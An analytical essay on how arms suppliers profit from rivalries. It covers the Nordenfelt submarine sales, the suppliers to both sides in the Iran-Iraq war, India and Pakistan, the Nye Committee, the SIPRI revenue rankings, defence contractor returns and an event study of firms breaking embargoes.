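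In the most famous two-sided sale of the period, the Swedish arms maker Thorsten Nordenfelt sold submarines to both Greece and the Ottoman Empire. He developed the steam-powered boats with George Garrett, an English clergyman. Greece received the first in 1886. It was 19.5 metres long and carried a single torpedo. According to Grace's Guide, a reference work on industrial history, the Greek navy never used it after the acceptance tests and scrapped it in 1901. The Ottomans nevertheless ordered two, each about 30 metres long with two torpedo tubes. Covert Shores' *Nordenfelt submarines* suggests that they may not have known the Greek boat would never enter service. They also had some military reasons to buy. *Osmanlı Bahriyesi'nde İlk Denizaltılar*, Mercan's study of the two Ottoman boats, explains that navies of the time thought submarines suitable for defending harbours and breaking blockades.

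After Nordenfelt sold Greece a submarine, the Ottomans placed a larger order with him because they thought the Greek boat threatened them. The perceived threat was enough to bring in the second sale, even though Greece couldn't use the boat.

Popular accounts credit the sales to Basil Zaharoff, Nordenfelt's salesman, who supposedly appealed to Greek patriotism and then to Turkish fear. According to *The Records of the Permanent Under-Secretary's Department, 1873-1939*, a British Foreign Office history, he sold submarines to the Greek, Ottoman and Russian navies. Vesperoni cites Grant for the Greek and Ottoman sales and Zaharoff's part in them, so the story has some scholarly support. The details are less certain. ELISME, a Greek institute for strategic studies, traces Zaharoff's role in the Greek purchase to a single source. The İstanbul Ansiklopedisi, a Turkish encyclopedia of Istanbul,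 records that Garrett came to the city and signed the Ottoman contract for the company. Zaharoff may still have arranged the deal that Garrett signed.

Other claims about Zaharoff deserve more caution. Vesperoni repeats that Zaharoff armed both sides in the Boer Wars, the Russo-Japanese War and the First World War, but cites Andrew Feinstein's *The Shadow World*, a modern exposé of the arms trade, rather than Grant. Biographers disagree even about Zaharoff's youth. In one version he fled to London after taking money from an uncle, and in another, which Mises Daily recounts, he had stolen goods from a merchant.

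The submarine sales were small. Greece paid £9,000 for its boat, according to ELISME, and the Sultan was willing to pay more for his. In June 1911 the Ottomans ordered a battleship from the British company Vickers for £1.8 million, 200 times the price of the Greek submarine. That order shows the risks of larger sales. *Our Dear Reşadiye*, an essay on the loans behind Ottoman naval rearmament, finds that the public fund-raising campaign credited with buying the ship contributed almost nothing. In 1914 Britain seized the battleship and another that the Ottomans had ordered, and the Ottomans went to war against Britain.

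### The Iran-Iraq war

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and the two countries fought until August 1988. Both exported oil, and both had just lost their main arms supplier. The United States had cut Iran off after the seizure of American hostages in 1979, and the Soviet Union suspended deliveries to Iraq when the war began. According to *Profiteering on the Iran-Iraq war*, a 1987 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, demand for weapons elsewhere was fairly low, so other manufacturers had strong reason to sell to Iran and Iraq.

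Both Iraq and Iran quickly gained arms suppliers after their war began. SIPRI's *The Iraq-Iran War and the Arms Trade* (1984) counted 18 arms suppliers to Iraq, up from 3 before the war, and 17 to Iran, up from 5. SIPRI's 1987 yearbook listed 28 countries that had supported both sides with weapons or with other help, such as spare parts, training and money, up from 10 on its list three years earlier. Counting weapons alone, Mofid's *The Economic Consequences of the Gulf War* (1990) lists 26 countries that had supplied both sides by 1986, 17 of which had begun doing so since 1983.

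Part of that increase was real. SIPRI attributed it to huge profits that attracted brokers, governments that relaxed their embargoes, and suppliers that wanted good relations with Iran once it looked unlikely to lose. But Iran bought in secret, and more of its supply routes came to light as the war went on, so some of the new names on the list may have been earlier suppliers that nobody had noticed.

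SIPRI also counted suppliers by country, not by company, and many of the deals took place without the government's knowledge. If one Swedish company sold to Iran and another to Iraq, Sweden was listed as supplying both sides, even though neither company had done so.

The list also doesn't show how much each country sold. The CIA's intelligence assessment *Iran-Iraq* (May 1984) estimated the value of the agreements that each supplier had signed with the two sides by the end of 1983.

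| Supplier | Agreements with Iran ($ million) | Agreements with Iraq ($ million) | Share of the larger customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 | 4,854 | over 99% |
| China | 502 | 3,822 | 88% |
| Eastern Europe | 398 | 3,212 | 89% |
| Soviet Union | 239 | 3,195 | 93% |
| Italy | 210 | 2,534 | 92% |
| North Korea | 987 | none | 100% |
| Brazil | 18 | 868 | 98% |
| South Korea | 275 | 423 | 61% |
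| Britain | 189 | 268 | 59% |
| Switzerland | 295 | 19 | 94% |
| Spain | 94 | 93 | 50% |
| All suppliers | 4,576 | 21,999 | 83% |

Most of the large sellers sold mainly to either Iran or Iraq and made some sales to the other. France is on SIPRI's list of countries that armed both, yet Iran accounted for less than 0.1 per cent of its agreements. South Korea, Britain and Spain divided their sales more evenly, but together they had only about 5 per cent of the market.

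The figures are rough. SIPRI relayed a report that North Korea supplied Iran with $800 million worth of arms in 1982, while the CIA put that year's deliveries at $361 million. Delivery totals can also include arms ordered before the war, as with at least $3 billion of the roughly $13 billion worth of weapons Iraq had received by the end of 1983.

Those earlier orders make it harder to judge how much suppliers gained from the war, because Iraq was already modernising its forces in 1980 and would have gone on buying anyway. For example, negotiations for Italy's largest contract, for 11 warships, began in 1978 and ended in late 1980, after the fighting had started, and Italy didn't expect to deliver the ships before 1985. The CIA counts the contract as a wartime sale, but Iraq might well have signed it in peacetime.

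### Sellers' motives and prices

The CIA found that suppliers had both political and economic motives. China's policy was to sell to any client who could pay in hard currency. North Korea earned as much as a third of its hard currency in 1983 from Iran, and also received oil. Western manufacturers had idle factories and faced a weak world market. Portugal, which wanted to build up its small arms industry, was apparently willing to let companies ship foreign weapons to Iran through its territory if Iran bought an equal amount of Portuguese weapons.

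Other sellers wanted influence or had interests to protect. Egypt supplied Iraq partly to repair its relations with other Arab states. Italy, which had 3,000 citizens and considerable business interests in Iran, gave in to Iranian pressure and signed arms deals worth at least $195 million from late 1983. The Soviet Union was Iraq's ally, but it had Eastern European countries sell to Iran to keep some connection with Tehran. Vesperoni's reasoning rules out this kind of two-sided supply for political reasons. MERIP, a magazine on the Middle East, reported in 1984 that Washington and Moscow both preferred to work through allies and clients, and seemed to want to keep their options open for after the war.

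Britain tried to treat both sides evenly in the Iran-Iraq War. *Arming Saddam* (1991), a briefing by the British group Campaign Against Arms Trade, describes a policy of refusing "lethal" equipment to both countries, although the government's head of arms exports said in 1986 that there was no such thing as a non-lethal weapon. British firms sold Iran engines for its British-made Chieftain tanks. A state-owned company also had permission to repair Chieftains that Iraq had captured from Iran, but Iraq reportedly never placed the order. In July 1985, 300 military Land Rovers and a large quantity of radar equipment went to Iraq to balance an export of ships to Iran.

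Selling to one side could also damage a supplier's relations with the other. North Korea's sales to Iran led to a break in diplomatic relations with Iraq, which the CIA thought probably outweighed any political benefit elsewhere in the region. Britain held back from selling Iran major weapons because, according to the CIA, it didn't want to endanger its relations with Oman and Saudi Arabia. After South Korea had sold Iran more than $100 million worth of munitions made under American licence, Washington pressed it to stop, and it reluctantly agreed to restrict its sales.

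Little is known about the prices, but the two buyers were in different positions. Iraq could buy Soviet-style tanks and guns from the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe, China or Egypt. When the Soviet Union suspended deliveries, Eastern European countries took more than $1 billion in orders in about six months, and the Soviet Union then resumed shipments. The embargo had lost the Soviet Union sales without stopping Iraq's war effort. According to CAAT, it also strengthened Iraq's ambition to build its own arms industry.

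Iran had fewer alternative suppliers, especially of spare parts for its American aircraft, because Washington was trying to block their sale. That should have let sellers charge it more. *Fanning the Flames* (Timmerman 1988) describes Iran's black market as a multi-billion-dollar business by 1986, with windfall profits that few countries could resist. Some of the profit became public in the Iran-contra affair, which revealed that American officials had secretly sold arms to Iran and that the proceeds had gone to rebels in Nicaragua.

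Private dealers had a smaller part in the Iran-Iraq War than their reputation suggests. In 1984 the CIA estimated that black-market and semi-legal deals came to no more than a few per cent of sales between governments. Many offers were frauds. Brokers promised helicopters, tanks and fighter aircraft they were unlikely to have, hoping to disappear with the deposit, and Iran had lost at least several hundred million dollars this way by the end of 1982. One dealer, however, bought tanks, howitzers and mortars that Iraq had captured from Iran, then sold them back to Iran.

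Money limited the trade more than any embargo did. The CIA concluded that suppliers would provide whatever Iran and Iraq could pay for, and sales figures support this. Iraq's new agreements fell from $7.5 billion in 1982 to about $1.6 billion in 1983, possibly for financial reasons, although the war was no less intense. Iran's agreements rose from $1.1 billion to $1.8 billion as its oil exports recovered. China, which had signed most of its Iraqi contracts in 1981 and 1982, agreed to sell Iran $445 million worth of tanks, artillery and other equipment in 1983. The CIA also warned that heavier fighting could reduce sales. If Iraq damaged Iran's oil installations, Iran would run short of cash, and suppliers were unlikely to offer it credit.

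Sellers could also gain from countries outside the war. Neighbouring Gulf states bought warships, fighter aircraft and missiles, partly out of fear that the Iran-Iraq War would spread. SIPRI notes that many of these purchases began before the war, in response to the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The boom faded as oil prices fell. Saudi Arabia renegotiated a large order for British aircraft, and Oman postponed its purchase of Tornado fighters.

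### New sellers and unpaid bills

The Iran–Iraq War helped some countries become major arms exporters. Brazil's annual arms sales rose from about $250 million when the war began to $1.7 billion in 1986, according to Mofid, and 37 per cent of its arms exports from 1982 to 1986 went to Iraq. Including direct and indirect sales to Iran, he estimates the two countries may have bought as much as half of Brazil's arms exports. China's share of arms imports by developing countries rose from 1.7 per cent in 1977–81 to 4.3 per cent in 1982–86, an increase he also attributes to the war.

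Brazil and China gained customers who would otherwise have bought little from them, so a larger share of their sales can count as a gain from rivalry than of French or Soviet sales. They also had more to lose from peace. Mofid, writing soon after the ceasefire, expected that Iran and Iraq might return to their traditional suppliers, leaving Brazil and China with industries they had built for the war.

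Iraq bought more arms than Iran and was worse at repaying its debts. The Library of Congress cites an American government estimate that Iraq imported about $24 billion of military equipment from 1981 to 1985. By 1984 the war was costing it $600–700 million a month, according to the CIA, while the loss of its Gulf terminals and a pipeline through Syria had cut its oil revenues by three quarters. Wealthy Arab states paid many of its bills, and the Soviet Union and France agreed to let it delay repaying its arms debts.

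France sold Iraq about $5 billion worth of arms in just over three years, mostly on credit and partly in exchange for oil, and Iraq took 40 per cent of French arms exports in 1982–83. By 1984 Iraq owed France more than $4 billion. The CIA reported that France hoped its support would lead to repayment in cheap oil and more orders from other Arab states. Saudi Arabia did buy $4 billion worth of French air defence systems, which press reports described as a reward for supporting Iraq.

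But a supplier that is owed that much money can't easily abandon its customer. In 1983 France provided Iraq with five strike aircraft from its own forces, which SIPRI attributed to fear of an Iraqi defeat. SIPRI also thought that very few suppliers seemed to want the war to end, and that France was possibly the exception. As a creditor, France had reason to want peace, since every month of fighting left Iraq with less money to repay it.

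In 1990, after the war had ended, Iraq still owed French arms companies £2.16 billion, according to CAAT. On 2 August, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the French government was due to sign a credit agreement to cover the debt. The United Nations imposed sanctions four days later. In 2004 the Paris Club, a group of creditor states that includes France, Britain and Russia, agreed to cancel 80 per cent of what Iraq owed its members. As a group, the creditors therefore never collected much of what had looked like revenue in the 1980s.

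The manufacturers didn't necessarily bear that loss, because an exporter with a government guarantee can profit from a sale on which its country loses money. British policy toward Iraq is an example. In 1983, when British industry's main lobby group was warning newcomers to stay out of Iraq, the government guaranteed a £250 million loan to Iraq and turned $200 million worth of cash contracts into credit. In return, Iraq promptly paid £30 million that it owed to British companies. The loan was officially for civilian trade, but the Campaign Against Arms Trade points out that it may have freed Iraqi money for the war. Britain nearly doubled its yearly credit to £340 million for 1989, then cut it to £250 million after Iraq fell almost £80 million behind on its payments. *The Observer* reported in 1990 that the government had been covering a bank's losses on earlier loans.

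Arms sales may also have prolonged the Iran-Iraq war. *Profiteering on the Iran-Iraq war* argues from shorter wars, including those between India and Pakistan, that the fighting could probably have stopped much sooner if weapons had been harder to get, though it acknowledges that nobody can be sure. Suppliers would have had to withhold weapons together, however, as the failure of the Soviet embargo had shown.

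### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have been rivals since they became independent in 1947, and their suppliers have changed several times. Vesperoni, again relying on Feinstein, reports that the German company Merex sold fighter aircraft to both in the 1960s despite an international ban. By the 1980s most of the trade followed Cold War lines. The Soviet Union was India's main supplier, and the United States had overtaken China as Pakistan's main supplier. India accounted for 70 per cent of South Asia's imports of major weapons in 1982–86, and Pakistan for 21 per cent.

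Countries with less at stake in the Cold War could sell to both India and Pakistan. SIPRI recorded in its 1987 yearbook that Sweden supplied howitzers to India and anti-aircraft missiles to Pakistan. Britain, although an American ally, sold India an aircraft carrier, fighters and helicopters, and sold Pakistan guns for its tanks.

Those tanks were Chinese, and other weapons also combined parts from different blocs. Pakistan planned to assemble Chinese fighters with American engines and electronics, and India ordered 11 American jet engines in 1986 despite all its Soviet equipment. A company that makes engines or guns can thus supply parts for a rival bloc's weapons even when its country is unlikely to sell the complete system.

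India objected to Washington's policy of reserving the right to cancel an approved arms agreement at any time, for any reason. Disagreements over how to safeguard American technology had held up earlier cooperation, and SIPRI doubted that much more cooperation would follow soon. The right to cancel helped the American government keep control of its weapons, but made them less attractive to India, which could buy from Moscow.

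The superpowers also helped to pay for the rivalry. According to SIPRI, India and Pakistan were among the world's poorest countries but could afford more weapons because of their financial arrangements with the Soviet Union and the United States. In 1986 the Reagan administration promised Pakistan $1.74 billion in credit for American arms and $2.28 billion in economic aid, subject to congressional approval. American manufacturers could therefore win Pakistani orders financed by their own government. The United States offered this support largely because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the sales weren't purely a result of Pakistan's rivalry with India.

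Suppliers' positions shifted again after the Cold War. By 2013 the United States, traditionally a supplier to Pakistan, was arranging large arms deals with India, which had rarely bought American weapons before. The rivalry between India and Pakistan has produced arms orders for more than 75 years, but no supplier could count on getting them.

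## Accounts and share prices of arms companies

Brokers who armed both sides seldom left accounts, but companies with shareholders have to publish theirs. In the 1930s the US Senate also obtained confidential papers from arms makers.

### The Nye Committee

In April 1934 the Senate set up a committee, led by Gerald Nye, a Republican from North Dakota, to investigate the munitions industry. The committee could compel companies to hand over their files. By early 1936 it had held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses, including members of the du Pont family and the banker J. P. Morgan Jr.

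Some of the most damaging evidence came from company letters. In one, a sales agent in South America regretted that the war between Bolivia and Paraguay seemed to be ending, because his business there would probably end too. Other papers showed that the American submarine builder Electric Boat and its British competitor Vickers had divided the world market between them, which could protect their profits from competition. The committee concluded that almost every American arms company it investigated had at some time paid foreign officials what amounted to bribes.

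The explosives maker Du Pont took about $1.2 billion in orders during the First World War, more than ten times its business in the previous four years, and paid dividends worth more than four times the face value of its original shares. Nobody would have bought that much powder in peacetime, so most of this gain came from the war. Such wartime profits are a poorer guide to what a company earns from an arms race that never leads to fighting.

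The committee failed to show that arms makers had caused the war. In its 1936 report, it conceded that the evidence didn't show that munitions makers alone started wars, but argued that companies with an interest in arming nations shouldn't be free to frighten them into it. To prove more, it would have needed evidence that governments would have decided differently without the companies, which sales ledgers can't provide. The inquiry ended soon after Nye accused the late President Woodrow Wilson of misleading Congress about the Allies' secret treaties. Democratic senators were furious, and the Senate cut off the inquiry's funding.

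### Revenue in the SIPRI Top 100

SIPRI ranks the world's hundred largest arms companies each year by arms revenue, using annual reports and press articles and estimating figures that companies don't publish. SIPRI (2025) put their combined arms revenue at a record $679 billion in 2024, up 5.9 per cent from 2023 after inflation. The 2025 total was $766 billion, according to Kommersant's *Оружейников построили по росту* (2026), a Russian newspaper's report on the new ranking. European companies contributed most of the increase as they raised output because of the war in Ukraine. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Sipri analysiert Waffenumsätze* (2026) adds that two newcomers specialising in AI grew especially fast.

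The 2025 total is almost 13 per cent above the 2024 total, but the difference does not measure growth because SIPRI gave the 2024 total in 2024 dollars, revises its data for all years annually, and does not include the same hundred companies each time.

Regional tension doesn't guarantee arms companies higher revenue. In 2024 Asia and Oceania was the only region where arms revenue fell, even though China's rivalry with the United States had not eased. SIPRI attributed the fall largely to a notable drop at Chinese companies.

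Rostec, the Russian state corporation, shows why revenue can't be used as a measure of profit. Its arms revenue rose by 24 per cent in 2025 to $40.3 billion, which moved it from seventh place to third. But according to Kommersant, SIPRI cautions that part of the increase may come from higher costs under sanctions, which Rostec passed on in its prices, rather than from delivering more weapons.

Suppose an arms maker has revenue of $100 million, costs of $92 million and a profit of $8 million. If its costs rise to $114 million and the government covers exactly the increase, its revenue rises to $122 million. The company has grown by 22 per cent in the ranking, although it has made no more weapons or profit than before.

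The Rostec figure is also uncertain. Rostec doesn't make weapons itself, so SIPRI adds up the military revenue of seven of its companies. SIPRI describes its Russian estimates as highly uncertain, and its ranking includes only one other Russian company, the shipbuilder USC, because data on the rest are too scarce. Subsidies and cheap bank loans support Russian arms production, so a profit Rostec reports could simply be support from the state that buys the weapons.

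Military sales made up 55 per cent of Rostec's revenue in 2022 and 75 per cent in 2025. SIPRI links the change to high demand for military equipment since the invasion of Ukraine. The military share can also rise because civilian business shrinks.

### Profits of American contractors

In the United States, contractors and their critics have argued for decades over whether military work is unusually profitable, partly because they use different measures. Contractors point to their operating margin, which is operating profit as a share of sales, while critics prefer the return on the money invested in the business.

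The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, explains that a company can have a low margin and still earn a high return if its customer finances the work (IDA 2013). Suppose a defence contractor and a commercial manufacturer each have annual sales of $100 million. The contractor makes a profit of $6 million on $20 million of its owners' money, a return of 30 per cent. The manufacturer makes $10 million on $50 million, a return of 20 per cent.

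The Pentagon finances much of arms companies' work. Under one common arrangement, it pays large companies 80 per cent of their costs as they incur them and small companies 95 per cent, according to *Contract Financing* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. A much older GAO study of 74 large contractors found that they earned 21.1 per cent before tax on the equity behind their defence sales and 22.9 per cent on the equity behind their commercial sales. Government money was the main reason the two returns were so close.

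The Pentagon's Contract Finance Study of April 2023, its first such review since 1985, found a clearer advantage for defence companies. The study covered 20 years, and three universities and a federally funded research centre did much of the research. According to *Defense Contract Financing and Payment* (2023), a commentary by the consultancy Dayton Aerospace, it compared listed companies that mainly do defence work with listed companies that mainly sell commercial products and services.

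Defence contractors did better on eight of nine financial measures, including return on assets, return on equity and total return to shareholders, according to Army Technology's *US Pentagon must create a level playing field for subcontractors* (2023). Their shareholders also did better than investors in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Industry associations had told the Pentagon that the industry's health was "fair to poor" or "at risk", but according to the study, this is difficult to reconcile with the data.

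Contractors' profit margins and cash flow were higher in 2010–2019 than in the previous decade. They paid much of the money to shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, which rose by 73 per cent. The ten largest contractors paid out $17 billion more in 2010–2019 than they generated in cash, according to *Defense Industry Crying Wolf on Its Finances* by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste. Over the 20 years, the share of available cash they spent on their own research fell from about 52 to 33 per cent. Buybacks make returns harder to compare because they reduce a company's equity. If profit stays at $6 million and equity falls from $30 million to $20 million, the return on equity rises from 20 to 30 per cent.

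The contractors may do better than commercial companies because their customer pays early and never goes bankrupt, which would be true even if the United States had no serious opponent. Their lead therefore doesn't measure how much they gain from rivalry. Their margins improved in the 2010s, even though American military spending fell in the first half of the decade. The study also didn't examine the Pentagon's profit policy in any depth, according to its summary in HSToday.

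The choice of comparison group matters a good deal. Wang and San Miguel argue in *The Excessive Profits of Defense Contractors* (2012) that a broad index is a poor benchmark because military contractors work in dozens of industries with different risks. They studied the accounts from 1950 to 2010 of 112 listed companies that were among the Pentagon's 500 largest contractors in 2008. For each year, they matched each contractor with the company closest to it in size among those in the same narrow industry that weren't on their list. The table gives the contractors' average lead in percentage points.

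| Measure | Matched by assets | Matched by revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit as a share of assets | +1.12 | +1.04 |
| Net profit as a share of shareholders' equity | +3.65 | +3.71 |
| Net profit as a share of sales | +0.28 | +0.45 |
| Operating profit as a share of sales | −0.09 (not significant) | +0.35 |

The contractors' average return on assets was 5.6 per cent, so a lead of about one percentage point is substantial. Their operating margins were about the same as those of the matched companies, which contradicts the industry's claim that it lags behind.

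But many of the 112 companies are hardly arms makers. The list includes the health insurer Humana and the oil company BP, and in 2008 the median company got less than 5 per cent of its revenue from these contracts. Wang and San Miguel also applied the 2008 list to every earlier year. They accept that this adds noise, but say it could only make a difference harder to find. It may also make the contractors look better, because a company that was still a leading contractor in 2008 had survived until then, while some of its matches from the 1950s or 1970s presumably went on to fail.

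Wang and San Miguel found that the contractors' lead in return on assets grew by 0.8 to 1.0 points after 1992, just after the Cold War had ended. They attribute the increase to mergers. In 1993 the deputy defence secretary told industry leaders that the Pentagon could no longer support so many companies, and a wave of takeovers followed, including Boeing's purchase of McDonnell Douglas. With fewer competitors, the remaining sellers could bargain harder, which fits the models of competing dealers. However, the period after 1992 also includes the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the test doesn't separate those years from the quieter 1990s.

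### Prices based on cost

In Vesperoni's model, what a buyer pays depends on its rival. For many of its weapons, though, the Pentagon estimates what the work will cost and negotiates a profit on top. According to GAO, its profit target depends on the risk of the work, the contractor's efficiency, the facilities it has to provide and whether the government is financing the contract. How much the military fears an opponent is not a factor. Growing rivalry can therefore bring a contractor more orders without making each one more profitable.

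Pricing by cost rewards expensive work. A 10 per cent profit is $10 million on an estimated cost of $100 million and $12 million on $120 million. The effect after signing depends on the type of contract. Ferris (2024) explains in *Corporate Value Creation and the Award of Procurement Contracts* that a cost-plus contract, which sets the profit margin in advance, suits projects whose costs are hard to predict, while a fixed price caps what the government pays and encourages the company to economise. Dayton Aerospace's commentator says that, in his experience, follow-on orders for a major weapon, where only one company can bid, tend to be more profitable than contracts awarded by open competition.

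Companies with both military and civilian customers may have another advantage. Suppose a factory makes goods for both, and its accountants move $1 million of shared overheads from the civilian products to the military ones. The company can charge the military $1 million more because the military price is based on cost, and its civilian revenue stays the same because the market sets the civilian price. The extra $1 million of profit appears in the accounts of the civilian business, although the military paid for it.

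In their review of earlier research, Wang and San Miguel report mixed evidence for this kind of cost-shifting. One study found that companies overfunded the pensions of employees on government contracts, then withdrew the surplus when those employees moved to other work. Another compared divisions within contractors. If cost-shifting explained the contractors' high profits, divisions with both government and commercial customers should have been the most profitable. But divisions serving only the government were the most profitable in some periods, and there was no significant difference in others.

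The Pentagon's profit formula applies to goods developed specifically for the government, so a company that sells the military much the same AI model as it sells to banks has more freedom over its price. An AI company whose software goes into another firm's weapon may not get the favourable payment terms that main contractors receive. Army Technology reported that subcontractors do an estimated 60 to 70 per cent of defence work but generally don't receive those terms.

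### How share prices react to war

The earnings in a company's annual accounts reflect many changes over the year, but share prices respond to news within hours or days, so economists can use them to isolate the effect of a single event. They usually do this with an event study, which compares how a share price moved after a surprise with how it probably would have moved otherwise.

The researcher first works out how closely the share normally follows the market. Suppose it tends to rise by 1.2 per cent when the market rises by 1 per cent. If the market rises by 1 per cent on the day of the event and the share rises by 3 per cent, the extra 1.8 per cent is the abnormal return. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days allows for news that leaks early or spreads slowly. One company's result could easily be chance, so researchers average over many companies and, ideally, many events.

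In *Detecting Illegal Arms Trade*, DellaVigna and La Ferrara (2010) used this method to look for companies breaking arms embargoes. They studied 153 listed arms makers and eight places under a United Nations embargo at some time between 1990 and 2005: Angola, Ethiopia, Liberia, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Somalia, Sudan and the former Yugoslavia. Most of these conflicts were civil wars. They picked 18 events during the embargoes that suddenly made the fighting worse or brought it closer to an end, and used histories of the wars and counts of news stories to check that each event was important and unexpected. The three-day window ran from the day before each event to the day after.

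A company that obeys an embargo gains nothing when the fighting gets worse, since it can't sell, and it may lose because the embargo will probably last longer. A company that breaks the embargo should benefit from the extra demand and the absence of law-abiding competitors. DellaVigna and La Ferrara couldn't see which companies were breaking the law, so they grouped companies by the perceived corruption of their home countries, expecting illegal sales to be less risky where corruption was high.

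| Event during an embargo | Abnormal return, low-corruption countries | Abnormal return, high-corruption countries |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting gets worse (8 events) | −0.54% | +1.06% |
| Fighting eases (10 events) | +0.32% | −0.49% |

When DellaVigna and La Ferrara combined both kinds of event, an escalation lowered companies' share prices by 0.42 per cent in low-corruption countries and raised them by 0.73 per cent in high-corruption ones. Share prices in countries that published little about their arms exports reacted in much the same way as those in high-corruption countries. The effects were larger for small companies, for which one illegal customer would matter more.

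Several checks make chance an unlikely explanation. The same test on 396 other dates, from the 200 trading days before and after the events, produced a gap between the groups as large as the real one only once. Companies in other industries didn't react. In 13 of the 18 events, prices in high-corruption countries moved in the direction the theory predicted. The result depends somewhat on which events are included, since adding 17 less surprising ones roughly halved the effect.

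The study also tested 33 events where no embargo was in force. If war in general raised demand for weapons, arms makers' shares should have risen when those conflicts got worse, but there was no significant effect and no difference between the groups. For all the companies together, there was no significant effect during embargoes either. In these wars, therefore, investors judged that worsening conflict helped companies that could sell when others couldn't, but not the arms industry in general.

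The sums were modest. The median company in a low-corruption country had a market value of $408 million, so an average escalation cost it about $1.7 million. From this and the likely length of an embargo, DellaVigna and La Ferrara estimate that it made about $2.9 million a year from selling to one of these countries when sales were legal. The median company in a high-corruption country made about $1.7 million a year from illegal sales. That estimate assumes that an average event changes the demand for arms by 40 per cent, which they could not measure. If the change is only 20 per cent, the profit is $2.2 million. Across all listed companies, profits would still total hundreds of millions of dollars a year for each country.

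### Gains that share prices miss

A share price can show how much more profit investors expect after a surprise, but not how much a company gains from a rivalry that everyone already knows about. Suppose an arms maker would be worth $10 billion in peace and $11 billion in war. If investors think war is 60 per cent likely, they will value it at $10.6 billion. When war breaks out, its value rises by only $0.4 billion, although it is worth $1 billion more than it would be in peace. DellaVigna and La Ferrara suspect that something like this explains why prices moved less when fighting eased, since investors can often see a ceasefire coming.

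Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. The United States had warned of an attack for weeks, so share prices probably reflected some of the risk before the fighting began. Three days after the invasion, Germany announced a €100 billion fund for its armed forces. Measuring price changes only up to the announcement misses the effect of much of the expected spending, while measuring them over a longer period combines the effects of the invasion, Germany's decision and whatever else happened that week.

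An abnormal return is also relative to the market. If war makes the market fall by 3 per cent and an arms maker that normally moves with it stays level, the company has an abnormal return of 3 per cent, but its shareholders are no richer. This may not matter much for a specialised arms maker, but a cloud or chip company has far more civilian business to lose in a war that damages the world economy, and its abnormal return would leave out part of that loss.

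DellaVigna and La Ferrara also have to assume that enough investors know, or correctly suspect, which companies are selling illegally. Share prices could move in the same way if investors wrongly believed that companies in corrupt countries were breaking embargoes.

Even when investors are well informed, a rise in a company's share price doesn't show who bought its weapons. The company may sell to a dealer who then ships them to the war zone, and its share price will rise much as if it had sold them there itself. DellaVigna and La Ferrara found 23 cases, involving 19 companies, in which a company's shares had reacted suspiciously at least twice in the same conflict. Fourteen of the 23 involved companies from low-corruption countries, where most of the companies in the study were based. With so few events for each company, some of the patterns could be coincidence, and the researchers chose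 not to name the companies. The United Nations investigators who monitored the embargoes mostly named brokers and other intermediaries, and none of the listed companies in the study appeared in their reports.

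## What states gain from supplying arms

Share prices reflect what investors expect an arms company to earn, but states often have other reasons to support its exports as well. *Business as Usual* (Perlo-Freeman, 2021), a study of the eleven largest arms exporters, explains why governments promote these sales. Exports help pay for developing new weapons and keep factories open between domestic orders. They also give the government a tool of foreign policy and support jobs that some towns depend on, even if arms production is a small part of the economy.

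### Export earnings and cheaper weapons

The United States delivered $197 billion worth of weapons and related support to 167 countries between 2002 and 2016, according to *Risky Business* (2018), a report by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Ten customers bought nearly two thirds of it. The manufacturers received most of the money, and the government had to spend some of its own to win the orders.

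States sometimes pay for the arms they supply. Egypt has received more than $50 billion in American grants for military equipment, training and services, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). American companies filled many of the orders, but American taxpayers paid for them. A supplier can also end up paying if it lends a customer the money and isn't repaid, as happened to Iraq's suppliers after the 1980s.

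Other subsidies are less visible. American law requires foreign governments that buy weapons through the Pentagon to pay part of the development costs, but the Pentagon can waive the charge. From 2012 to 2017 it waived $16 billion on sales worth $250 billion, or about 6 per cent of their value, according to POGO's *Audit Finds Pentagon Waived Requirement to Repay Taxpayers $16 Billion*. One accepted reason for a waiver is that the United States might otherwise lose the sale. A waiver granted for that reason loses the government money only if the customer would have bought the weapons anyway.

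The supplier's own army can still benefit if exports make each weapon cheaper. Suppose a helicopter factory costs $200 million a year to keep open, and each helicopter needs another $10 million of labour and materials. If the army buys 20 a year, they cost $20 million each. If a foreign customer buys 20 more, the cost falls to $15 million each, and the army saves $100 million a year.

GAO's *Defense Trade* (1999) examined whether export sales had reduced what the Pentagon paid for five weapon systems. For three of them, the Hellfire missile, the Black Hawk helicopter and the Humvee, the Army did not cut its budget. Its programme offices spent the excess money on more equipment or on unspecified needs. The Army may have gained from the exports, but taxpayers didn't pay less.

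If the two sides in a conflict made peace, a supplier could recover some of its lost export earnings by looking for other customers. Beppu (2023), in *Diffusion of war through arms trade*, studied how the small arms trade changes when conflicts end. Sales to the country where the conflict took place fell only if it ended in a peace agreement, not if one side won or the fighting gradually stopped. After an agreement, suppliers exported significantly more to other countries.

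Beppu illustrates this with two suppliers that each have one customer of their own and compete for a third. Each additional weapon costs more to produce than the last. If one supplier's own customer makes peace and stops buying, that supplier can produce its remaining weapons more cheaply, so it sells more to the shared customer. With the price and cost values that Beppu uses for his general result, the lost customer had bought 60 per cent of the supplier's weapons. The supplier replaces 38 per cent of those lost sales, and its profit falls by 42 per cent. Its sales to the customer that made peace therefore overstate what it gained from the conflict.

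### Exports to states at war

Many exporting states promise not to sell weapons that would make a conflict worse. Perlo-Freeman tested whether they hold back, using 30 cases between 2000 and 2018, nearly all of them wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. His research is part of a World Peace Foundation project whose website, *Who arms War?*, reports that the leading exporters supplied weapons to 31 of 32 wars this century.

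The table shows how many of these wars each state fought in, and how many others it supplied. The last column comes from a separate analysis of sales to 162 countries from 1990 to 2018. That analysis also covers minor conflicts, with at least 25 battle deaths in a year.

| Exporter | Fought in | Supplied heavily | Supplied lightly | Effect of conflict on the chance of a delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
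| United States | 4 | 7 | 11 | None found |
| Russia | 3 | 15 | 6 | Higher in wars |
| Germany | 1 | 7 | 7 | None found |
| France | 3 | 4 | 12 | Higher in minor conflicts (weak evidence) |
| China | 0 | 7 | 10 | None found |
| Britain | 3 | 4 | 11 | None found |
| Spain | 3 | 3 | 9 | Unclear |
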